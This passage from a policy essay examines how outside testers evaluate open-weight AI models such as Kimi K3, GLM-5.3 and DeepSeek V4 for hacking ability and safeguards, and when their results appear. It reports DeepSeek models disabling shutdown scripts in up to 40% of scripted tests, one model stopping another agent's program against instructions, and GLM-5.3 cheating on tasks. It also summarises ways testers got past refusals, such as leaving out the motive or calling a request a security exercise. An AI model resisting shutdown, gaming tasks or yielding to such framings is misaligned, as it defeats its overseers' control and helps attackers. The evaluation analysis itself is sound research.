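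This is mainly an argument for publishing weights, not a reason to withhold the developer's own results. OpenAI released gpt-oss with a study of its worst-case risks, and outsiders could still check the work.

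## Who tests the models afterwards, and how late?

Government institutes, security companies, nonprofits, universities and rival developers test open-weight models, usually after release. None is responsible for testing every model, so coverage depends on which releases attract attention. For prominent 2026 models, outside testers published results between four days before the weights were released and fifteen weeks after. Most of these results were about hacking.

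### The outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, publish some of the most detailed tests, sometimes jointly. They can also get access that other testers lack. To compare models' raw abilities, they run American closed models with the outer filters switched off. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government agency for information technology, published two rounds of hacking tests on open-weight models in October 2026.

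Security companies can be quicker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry and Semgrep had tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 by 25 June 2026, nine days after its release. They found it on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws. Such tests can be very simple. Cisco took 50 harmful prompts at random from a public collection, and DeepSeek-R1 complied with all of them, according to Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an F in Safety From Researchers*. If R1 had blocked 6% of such prompts, it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing on all 50. The small sample was therefore enough to show that R1's refusals were weak, but not what R1 could help an attacker do.

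Academics tend to cover more kinds of risk. In a January 2026 safety report, Ma and 20 co-authors tested six models, including Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL, on text and images. They complain that most evaluations cover only one type of input or one kind of threat, which makes it hard to tell whether models are getting safer overall.

China has outside testers too. Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models, and DeepSeek paid it to assess V4 Pro 0813. Most companies that had previously commissioned such audits were American (范, 2026, *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本*). Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, also tests Chinese models.

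### Kimi K3, four days before the weights

The British and American institutes published their first results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, during the eleven days between the model's hosted launch and the release of its weights.

Their main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches, the highest of which is running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the highest milestone, while the most capable closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

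The institutes also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the leading American models to between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. One success shows that K3 can complete the attack, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it would, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 45%.

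The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody was defending it, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and its builders had left a route for the attacker. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The closed models ran without their filters, so the scores compare what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. Someone who cannot get past a closed model's filters might achieve more with K3, even though K3 is weaker.

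To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that researchers developed for human examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. On CAISI's published scale, 400 more points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise that chance to about 91%. The method can score a model that has missed some tests, but the score is less certain. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so its overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone.

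In this rare case, an outside result appeared while the developer could still withhold the weights. Moonshot released the weights on the date it had promised. The hacking results made that decision easy to defend, since K3 was well behind the leading models, so we can't tell whether a more worrying result would have changed the company's mind. The assessment did not cover biological or chemical risks.

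### GLM-5.2 and requests that hide their purpose

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model on hacking, safeguards, and resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. Z.ai had reported no results of its own for any of the three.

GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how CAISI framed the request. It refused most of 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a criminal motive, so an attacker could avoid refusals by leaving out the motive.

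This helps explain why GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks. The model would have looked cautious if it had been scored on openly malicious requests, but SaferAI's score made it look as if it had no safeguards. SaferAI's biology result is harder to reconcile with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese ones, which means it must have declined some. The testers used different questions, and CAISI's are private.

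None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried against GLM-5.2 succeeded, and the model appeared to withstand CAISI's tailored attacks for longer than other open-weight models did. This resistance matters to a business that lets a model read its email, but it doesn't stop someone who runs the model from using it maliciously.

In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GLM-5.2 could reverse-engineer software and write custom attacks but solved none of the scenarios requiring a long chain of steps. It often completed the reconnaissance or the first break-in but failed at later steps. Irregular and CAISI both judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, as did the UK AI Security Institute on its narrower hacking tasks. Three testers using different tasks are unlikely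 to agree by accident, so this is probably a good estimate of what the unmodified model could do.

### GLM-5.3 and a misleading first score

GLM-5.3, which Z.AI announced on 14 August, attracted more testers than its predecessor. CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In late October, Irregular reported that the model had completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

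*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Claude with its safeguards in place. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells a competing product. Still, weak safeguards in GLM-5.3 are not surprising, because CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2 never refused to build attacks in its ExploitBench test.

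Even a competent tester can get a badly wrong result at first, as the Japanese institute did. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how the institute ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 and got an average of 0.61 points out of 16. GLM-5.2 had scored 2.80, so the new model appeared to be much worse.

The institute found in its records that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. The software connecting the model to the test was mishandling the model's reasoning, which it writes out before it acts. The institute changed three settings so that the model ran explicitly in reasoning mode and could see its earlier reasoning at each new step. GLM-5.3 then scored 8.34, nearly fourteen times its earlier score, and could run code of its choice on seven of the tasks. The institute doesn't know which change mattered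 most because it made all three together.

ExploitBench is public, so we can compare what different testers found. The table converts every score to a percentage.

| Model | Tester | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Japan's AI Safety Institute, first settings | 17.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | Japan's AI Safety Institute, corrected settings | 21.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July report | 21.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 assessment | 24% |
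| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute, first settings | 3.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute, corrected settings | 52.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | about 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, best of three attempts per task | about 61% |

After the correction, the testers' results agree well. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is higher, as we would expect, since CAISI counted the best of three attempts and the Japanese institute allowed only one.

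In autumn 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek's models easier to hack and less reliable than some American ones, and the US commerce secretary called relying on them "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objected that CAISI had used private benchmarks that nobody else could reproduce, and called the evaluation industrial policy. The objection is reasonable for CAISI's private tests, including its biology questions, but much weaker for ExploitBench, where the Chinese developer's own score is close to CAISI's. Private tests do have one advantage, since developers can't train a model on the questions.

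High scores can also mislead, because a model that finds the answer without doing the task gets credit for a skill it may not have. In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this behavior as cheating.

### Shutdown tests on DeepSeek's models

Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, including some on whether it would let someone turn it off. The model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, Reuters reported, but in only 2% when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

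The 39% is close to the 40% that Concordia AI found for V4 Pro 0813 without guardrails, but the models and tests were different. The fall to 2% is better evidence about the cause. If a one-sentence instruction nearly removes the behaviour, the model is probably pursuing its task too single-mindedly rather than acting on a strong drive to preserve itself. In another test, V4.1-Flash stopped a different AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with it, so clear instructions help but don't always work. A tester who had tried only one wording could have published either 39% or 2% as the model's rate of resisting shutdown.

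Concordia AI took more care than most testers to check its own results. It looked for test questions that the model might have seen in training, and it read the logs for signs that the model had recognised the test, refused a task it could have done or found an unintended shortcut. It found that the model often recognised the shutdown tests as tests and showed some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit weaknesses in the test environment. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, stresses that the shutdown tests were scripted scenarios and that nobody had seen the behaviour in live use.

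### Hosted tests and self-run tests

An outside tester can send requests to a model that someone else is hosting, or download the weights and run them. With a hosted model, the tester needs no special hardware, which matters for a model as large as K3. But the tester may not know what filters the host has added, and the host can change them without notice. With downloaded weights, the tester knows which files produced the result and can repeat the test years later.

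CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with no added filters, as an attacker might. It warned that tests through Z.AI's service could give different results, especially for safeguards. Self-run tests can go wrong too, because the tester has to choose the settings. CAISI used a compressed version of the weights that Z.AI appeared to serve to customers, and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.AI's published scores. That check would probably have revealed a mistake like the one in Japan.

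Even so, CAISI did not test versions of the model with its refusals removed, which an attacker could use. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Comparing hosted and unfiltered versions of a model is difficult because other settings can differ too. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's service with its filter active, and again on a third party's servers without one. K3 used its reasoning mode only in the first test, so any difference between the results could come from the filter, the reasoning or both. Separating their effects would require testing every combination of filter and reasoning mode, which takes four sets of tests instead of two.

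### How late the results arrive

The evaluation lag is the time from a model's release to its first public safety evaluation. Each part of that definition can be interpreted in more than one way. GLM-5.2 is the best example because many of its dates are known. Z.AI published the weights on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later.

| Event | Days after release | Share of the 59 days |
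|---|---|---|
| Axios reports tests by Graphistry and Semgrep, 25 June | 9 | 15% |
| CAISI completes its assessment, 8 July | 22 | 37% |
| CAISI publishes it, 17 July | 31 | 53% |
| SaferAI's results appear in the press, around 4 August | 49 | 83% |
| Z.AI announces GLM-5.3, 14 August | 59 | 100% |

CAISI completed its government evaluation after little more than a third of the model's time as Z.AI's newest, but released it nine days later, when more than half of that time had passed. Officials may have seen the assessment before its release, but companies deciding whether to use the model could not.

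GLM-5.2 was available as a hosted service by 14 June, before its weights or even a model card had been released, according to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026). Starting the count there adds only two days. The end date matters more. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, so GLM-5.2 remained its newest downloadable model for about 73 days. CAISI published 42% of the way through that period, and SaferAI published 67% of the way through.

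The lag also depends on the type of test, so a single number for the whole model would hide differences. The nine-day figure is for skill at security work, while the first of these results to cover biology or refusals came after 31 days.

Other models had very different lags. In the next table, the release dates for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are when the weights came out.

| Model | Release | Tester and main subject | Results public | Lag in days |
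|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | UK AISI and CAISI, hacking | 23 July | −4 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | Agarwal, several areas | 10 August | 14 |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | CAISI, hacking | 17 September | About 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | Fasano and colleagues, hacking and safeguards | 29 September | About 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | Japan's AI Safety Institute, hacking | 30 October | About 63 |
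| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 17 October | Fangcun AI, behaviour as an agent | By 27 October | 10 or fewer |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 13 August | Concordia AI, five areas | 26 November | 105 |

The broadest assessment in the table took the longest, and DeepSeek had released three more models by the time it appeared. Outside researchers published an evaluation of an older Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, on 3 April 2026. Moonshot had replaced K2.5 with K2.6 by early July at the latest, when CAISI was testing K2.6, and then released K3. K2.5 was therefore Moonshot's newest model for at most three months after the evaluation was published.

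A model's test results remain useful after its successor appears, since people keep using the old weights, but readers may wrongly apply them to the new model. On 2 October the Japanese institute reported that advanced attack-writing ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about five weeks. Four weeks later it published the much higher score for GLM-5.3. Likewise, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* responded to alarm about GLM-5.3 by pointing out that Kimi K3 had never run its own code on ExploitBench. That was true of K3 but was not evidence about GLM-5.3, which did so on seven tasks when tested in Japan.

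Computing time explains little of the delay. GLM-5.3 needed about 74 hours of running time for all 41 ExploitBench tasks, at an estimated cost of $679. People need longer to set up a test, notice that 32 tasks went ungraded, work out why and write up the result. Adding staff would probably shorten the delay more than adding chips, at least for automated tests like this one. Z.AI could also have shortened it by publishing its own results for GLM-5.2.

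### What later tests cannot supply

Outsiders cannot test models as fast as developers release them. CAISI published assessments of three Chinese models between mid-July and mid-September 2026. The nine Chinese companies that SemiAnalysis reviewed have released an average of about a dozen models a month since 2021, although many are small or closed. Testing the strongest models first makes sense, but a less prominent one may be dangerous in a single area, such as biology.

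Testers also cover some risks more than others. Hacking tests are popular partly because software can run an attack and record whether it worked, while a biology answer may need a specialist to judge it and a laboratory to confirm it. So the many results on GLM-5.3's hacking ability don't mean that testers found hacking to be its greatest danger.

Some questions can be answered only with the developer's records. The flaws in ExploitBench are public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included descriptions of them, or even working attacks. The Japanese institute could not tell whether the model had recalled a solution or worked one out. This matters because only a model that can work out attacks is likely to be able to exploit flaws nobody has described. Graphistry had a similar problem when it suggested that Z.AI might have trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 without permission.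 Outsiders can suspect this from a model's behaviour, but settling it would take Z.AI's training records, and the company did not respond to Axios.

A low score from an outside test is also weaker evidence than a high one. The Japanese institute ran GLM-5.3's attack code and confirmed that it worked. But when a model fails, the tester may have chosen poor settings, and an attacker can try others. The institute warned that failure under one set of conditions does not show that a model lacks the ability. It also tested V8 outside the browser, so an attacker using a successful exploit would still have to get past the browser's other protections.

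Tests run after a model's release can at most influence the next release. DeepSeek published its policy on open-weight releases about a week after Concordia AI's assessment, and ChinaTechNews reports that the policy draws on a risk framework that Concordia AI helped to write. A week is very little time to draft a 12-page policy, so the company had probably planned both together rather than reacting to the 40% shutdown result. Under the policy, future model cards must state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it decided to publish, which would give outside testers something to check from the day of release.

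Once a model is in circulation, late test results are most useful to people defending against it. The Japanese institute suggests using the results to decide which software flaws to fix first. If a downloadable model can now exploit a flaw, a company would confirm from the test records which weakness the attack used, then check whether it runs the affected version, whether outsiders can reach that software, and whether it has installed the patch. The institute has not yet tested whether this leads to better decisions than existing lists of dangerous flaws.

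## How much does the missing evidence matter?

The case for worrying about missing evaluations has four premises:

1. Nobody can undo a release of weights.
2. Users can remove a model's safeguards.
3. Some open-weight models are capable enough to contribute to serious harm.
4. Without published tests, nobody knows which models those are.

If all four premises are true, a developer that publishes weights without test results exposes everyone else to a permanent risk of unknown size. But only the fourth premise is about evaluations, and the other three would be just as true of a dangerous model published with extensive test results.

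The first premise is sound, but permanence matters more in some fields than in others. Software companies can repair the flaws that an old model can exploit, so a fixed set of weights becomes somewhat less useful to hackers over time. No one can repair the human body's weaknesses in the same way, so good advice on growing a pathogen stays useful.

The second premise is also sound, and attackers often don't need to remove the safeguards. Z.AI said it had protected GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks (ChinaTechNews, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). But Ament, Edelman and Barry report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) that they used the model to build attacks on web browsers, and no host refused, including Z.AI. They had simply described the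 work as a security exercise.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The third premise depends on what open models can do, which researchers often express as a lag behind closed models. The lag gives defenders time to prepare, because they can see from closed models what open ones may soon be able to do.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed models in hacking. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

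The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, the hardest of which require a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. The higher figure comes from attacks on simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan.

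Other estimates vary widely. Barry applied Epoch AI's hacking index to GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Across 17 benchmarks of many skills, open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, which keep their questions secret, but 4 to 6 months on public ones.

| Comparison | Open models' lag |
|---|---|
| Hacking, open models of January to September 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
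| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Many skills, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Many skills, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

One reason for the spread is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so that scores overstate their models' ability. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to popular benchmarks in a way that somewhat reduced its general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but the difference between public and private results also supports that suspicion. Part of that difference may come from the testing itself, because people who run private benchmarks often use third-party hosts to keep their questions from the developer, and a badly configured host lowers an open model's score.

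The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. AISI looks at which closed model a new open model resembles. The 17-benchmark estimate instead measures the time between the first closed model reaching a given score and the first open model reaching it. Suppose closed models reach 30% in January and 40% in June, and the first open model to pass either level scores 41% in November. AISI's method would give a lag of five months. The other method would give ten months for the first level and five for the second, an average of seven and a half. Both answers are valid, but AISI's is closer to what a defender needs to know on the day a model is released.

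The choice of starting date can also shift the estimated lag by a couple of months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, seem to count Barry's six to seven months back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. Counting from its release would give a lag of about four or five months, well within AISI's range.

The risk from open models can grow even if their lag behind closed models stays the same, because open models keep improving. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July, AISI could not say whether open models would repeat them. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the open model matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights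 in November, about five months after Mythos 5 appeared.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the average lag of four months corresponded to 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### From a test score to an attack

In Epoch AI's experiments, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into attacks on Firefox. This is the clearest public evidence that an open model can do something harmful outside a benchmark. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on research and preparation, and each successful attack then cost about $1,000 in computing. They spent a similar sum on Google Chrome and failed, but they warn that better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

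Anthropic had already reported that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes. Now anyone can download a model that does this kind of work, whereas an attacker previously needed rare expertise or access to a restricted model.

Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that someone with a working attack would still have to set up a malicious website and get Firefox users to visit it. Ordinary criminals manage both, so this is a modest obstacle.

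The third premise has much less support in biology. According to The Next Web, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, and Concordia AI's findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 also give some reason for concern. But nobody has published a trial measuring how much a current open model helps novices in the laboratory.

### Documented misuse

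The best-documented harm from open weights is child sexual abuse material made with modified image generators. It is serious and already widespread, and it does not depend on a breakthrough in capability.

There is less evidence about hacking. In June 2026, Axios saw screenshots from online forums where hackers explained how to get around GLM-5.2's refusals, and a security consultant described similar talk on Russian-language forums. The consultant also said that much of the AI-made malware found so far was poor, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI at scale. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, found that attackers do use AI to improve phishing messages and copy websites, but found little evidence that they commonly use it to discover new flaws. Criminals can still exploit years-old flaws on many systems, so they have little reason to look for new ones.

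More serious attacks have occurred. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists an espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely by itself, the break-in at Hugging Face, and reported attacks on government bodies in an Asian country by suspected Chinese actors. The first involved Anthropic's Claude and the second an experimental OpenAI model, both closed. Booz Allen does not name the model in the third.

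This doesn't show that criminals prefer closed models. Anthropic could report the espionage campaign because it could see how its customers were using Claude, but nobody has such records for a model running on an attacker's own machine. Suppose investigators could identify the model behind one in twenty attacks that used open weights. After ten such attacks, there would be a 60% chance that they had not identified the model in any of them. The lack of known incidents is therefore good evidence against a catastrophe, which people would notice whatever model had caused it, but weak evidence against a steady rise in ordinary crime.

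### Does one more release add anything?

Many supporters of open weights accept that a model could help an attacker, but ask how much help it adds beyond search engines, textbooks and the models already available. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this question of marginal risk central to the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask anyone who claims a risk to identify the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, show what risk open models add, consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties. When they applied this framework to earlier studies, they found that most had not done enough to establish a marginal risk.

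It is a good framework, but it doesn't excuse missing evaluations. A developer cannot show that a release adds little risk without measuring both the new model and the older ones. The 2024 findings also concern much weaker models, none of which could have done what GLM-5.3 did to Firefox. Small increases in risk can also add up over many releases.

Lambert made the boldest recent version of the argument in the autumn of 2026. GLM-5.3 had roughly the abilities that made Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview in April, yet more than a month after its weights came out, there was little public sign of change. Lambert concluded that even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the result would have been more "an acceleration than a step change in risk". A wave of critical software flaws followed in October, including ones in PHP and GitLab. Lambert largely kept the original view but admitted being nervous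 about it, and conceded that "fine" undersells the disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. A wave of disclosures is ambiguous evidence, because researchers disclose flaws so that companies can fix them.

But the fact that little happened in September is weak evidence of what would have happened if attackers had had Mythos Preview in April. Nearly five months passed between the announcement of that model and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. During that time, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to its model, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic has an interest in presenting this programme as a success, and finding a flaw does not fix it. Still, an attacker using GLM-5.3 in September faced better-prepared targets than one with Mythos would have faced in April. If that is part of why so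 little happened, the lag between closed and open models helped limit the harm.

### The cost of running a large model

Another objection is that few criminals can run the strongest open models. If hardware needs grow in proportion to the number of parameters, running a compressed Kimi K3 would take about a dozen NVIDIA B300 processors, three times as many as running Inkling. That rules out someone with a gaming computer, though not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

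Attackers can also rent access cheaply. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they resembled. Renting leaves records, and the host can suspend the account, but AISI met few refusals when it used such hosts. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, and AISI got past this by asking again.

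Hardware also becomes less of a barrier over time. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that run on a consumer graphics processor trail the best models by a year or less. If that continues, hardware will only delay widespread misuse by months, and developers should evaluate the smaller models in a family as carefully as the largest.

### What defenders gain

Open models also help people defend computer systems, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face during its break-in. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because attackers adapt faster than defenders. In his example, reported by The Next Web, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot.

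Each is right about a different kind of defender. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can put a new model to work the same day. A company like that gains a lot from a model it can run privately and that does not refuse to examine malicious code. A hospital with old equipment and a small IT department may be unable to install a fix for months, however quickly someone else finds the flaw. Even well-run software companies have trouble keeping up. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 produced its fastest Firefox attack in 12 hours.

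The balance may also differ between fields. In software, the skill that finds a flaw also helps to repair it, so a model gives defenders some of the same help it gives attackers. A model that can troubleshoot growing a pathogen gives much less help to the people who would have to develop and distribute a vaccine. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall in hacking, and the evidence does not yet settle the question.

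Closed models can be jailbroken too. FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that work on many kinds of harmful request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who can jailbreak a stronger closed model gains less from a weaker open one, so these failures reduce the marginal risk of an open release. But the developer of a closed model can block a jailbreak once it learns of it. The comparison also varies by company, since Claude Opus 4.7 refused consistently in SaferAI's tests.

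### What a published evaluation would change

Information is valuable if it could change what somebody does. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit G, and that with probability p the model is dangerous and its release would cause harm H. Releasing it untested produces G − pH on average. A developer with a perfect test would release only a safe model, which produces (1 − p)G. The value of the test is the difference:

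(1 − p)G − (G − pH) = p(H − G)

If p is 5%, G is 10 and H is 100, the untested release is worth 5 on average and a perfect test adds 4.5. Real tests make mistakes, and one that missed 40% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones as dangerous would add only 1.75. If the results arrived after the release, they would add nothing to this decision.

The developer may still see no reason to test. Suppose it receives the whole benefit of a release but bears only 5% of the harm. If it released a dangerous model, it would bear 5 units of harm and gain 10 units of benefit, so no test result would change its decision, even though the release would be very bad for everyone else. This gives outsiders a reason to want a say in the decision. A private test would inform the developer just as well as a published one, so the case for publication depends on what other people could do with the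 results.

An evaluation could help defenders prepare for hacking by open models. Because these models have followed closed ones by several months, defenders already know roughly what is coming, and a single evaluation tells them less than it otherwise would. Its details can still be useful. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox relied partly on a previously unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it on 27 October, about two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out. If the flaw already existed in August, similar tests during Z.AI's two-week delay might have led to a fix before anyone could download the model.

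If safety results were published, buyers could compare safeguards as well as prices. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost AISI $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A bank might reasonably choose the cheaper model and spend some of the savings on filters, but it would need to know where the model is weak. Many buyers may not check, since downloads are almost unrelated to safety documentation, but published results would help those who do and the customers whose data they handle.

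With published evaluations, regulators would know which releases deserve attention. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing hacking risk covers certain closed models but so far no open ones, according to The Next Web. Officials who cannot tell a dangerous release from a harmless one may ignore both or restrict both. Restricting both would deprive hospitals, researchers and small companies of models that pose little risk, so developers of harmless models have their own reason to want results published.

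### Harm from the release and harm from not knowing

An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous, but it cannot make the weights safe or force anyone to withhold them. Z.AI publicly warned of GLM-5.3's hacking ability and still published the weights two weeks later. If criminals use GLM-5.3 to rob people, the cause will be the release and its weak safeguards, and a longer model card would not have stopped them. More published testing would not have prevented synthetic abuse images either, since everyone involved has known for years what modified image generators can do.

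DeepSeek's V4 preview is closer to a case where the only problem is not knowing how safe the model is. Outside tests later found it worse at hacking than the leading closed models, so its release may have added little hacking risk. The missing results still left every host and customer to test the model, trust it without evidence or go without it. That burden is real but much smaller than the harm a dangerous model could do, and outside testers can reduce it within weeks.

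The fourth premise therefore needs narrowing. Somebody usually finds out how well a prominent model can hack, though often after its release. It may be true that nobody outside the developer knows what less prominent models and modified versions can do, or above all what models can do in biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results, and there is no comparable public record of how closely open models follow closed ones in biology. The public would learn more from a developer's own tests in biology than in any other field, and the developer would have to run them before the release, because there is no update to install afterwards.

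## What does the law require before weights are released?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, the United States or China requires every developer of an open-weight model to publish a safety evaluation before releasing the weights. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to test them, but most of the results go to a regulator in confidence. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their results, but only for models above a training-compute threshold ten times the EU's. China requires tests of public AI services, mostly for forbidden content.

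| Law | Who it covers | What they must test | What they must publish | What only an authority sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary models | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU | Nothing specific | A summary of the training content | Technical documentation on request, unless the model is open-source |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Systemic risks, including by adversarial testing | A summary of the training content | Notification of the model, test results, serious incidents |
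| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Catastrophic risks, by the developer's own methods | A safety framework and a summary of results | Safety incidents, risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | Much the same risks | Much the same documents | Safety incidents, on a shorter deadline |
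| US federal framework | Certain closed models | Hacking risk, voluntarily | No known requirement | The model itself, before release |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Services open to the public in China | Mainly content | The service's filing details | Test results |

### The European Union's open-source exemption

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ operations (single steps of arithmetic). Training a model with about one billion parameters typically takes that many, so nearly every prominent open-weight model qualifies. Uploading weights to a public repository counts as placing a model on the market, and the developer, rather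 than the repository, bears the legal duties of a provider. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as of July 2026, sets four duties for ordinary general-purpose models. The developer must:

- keep technical documentation, including how it tested the model and the results, and give it to the authorities on request
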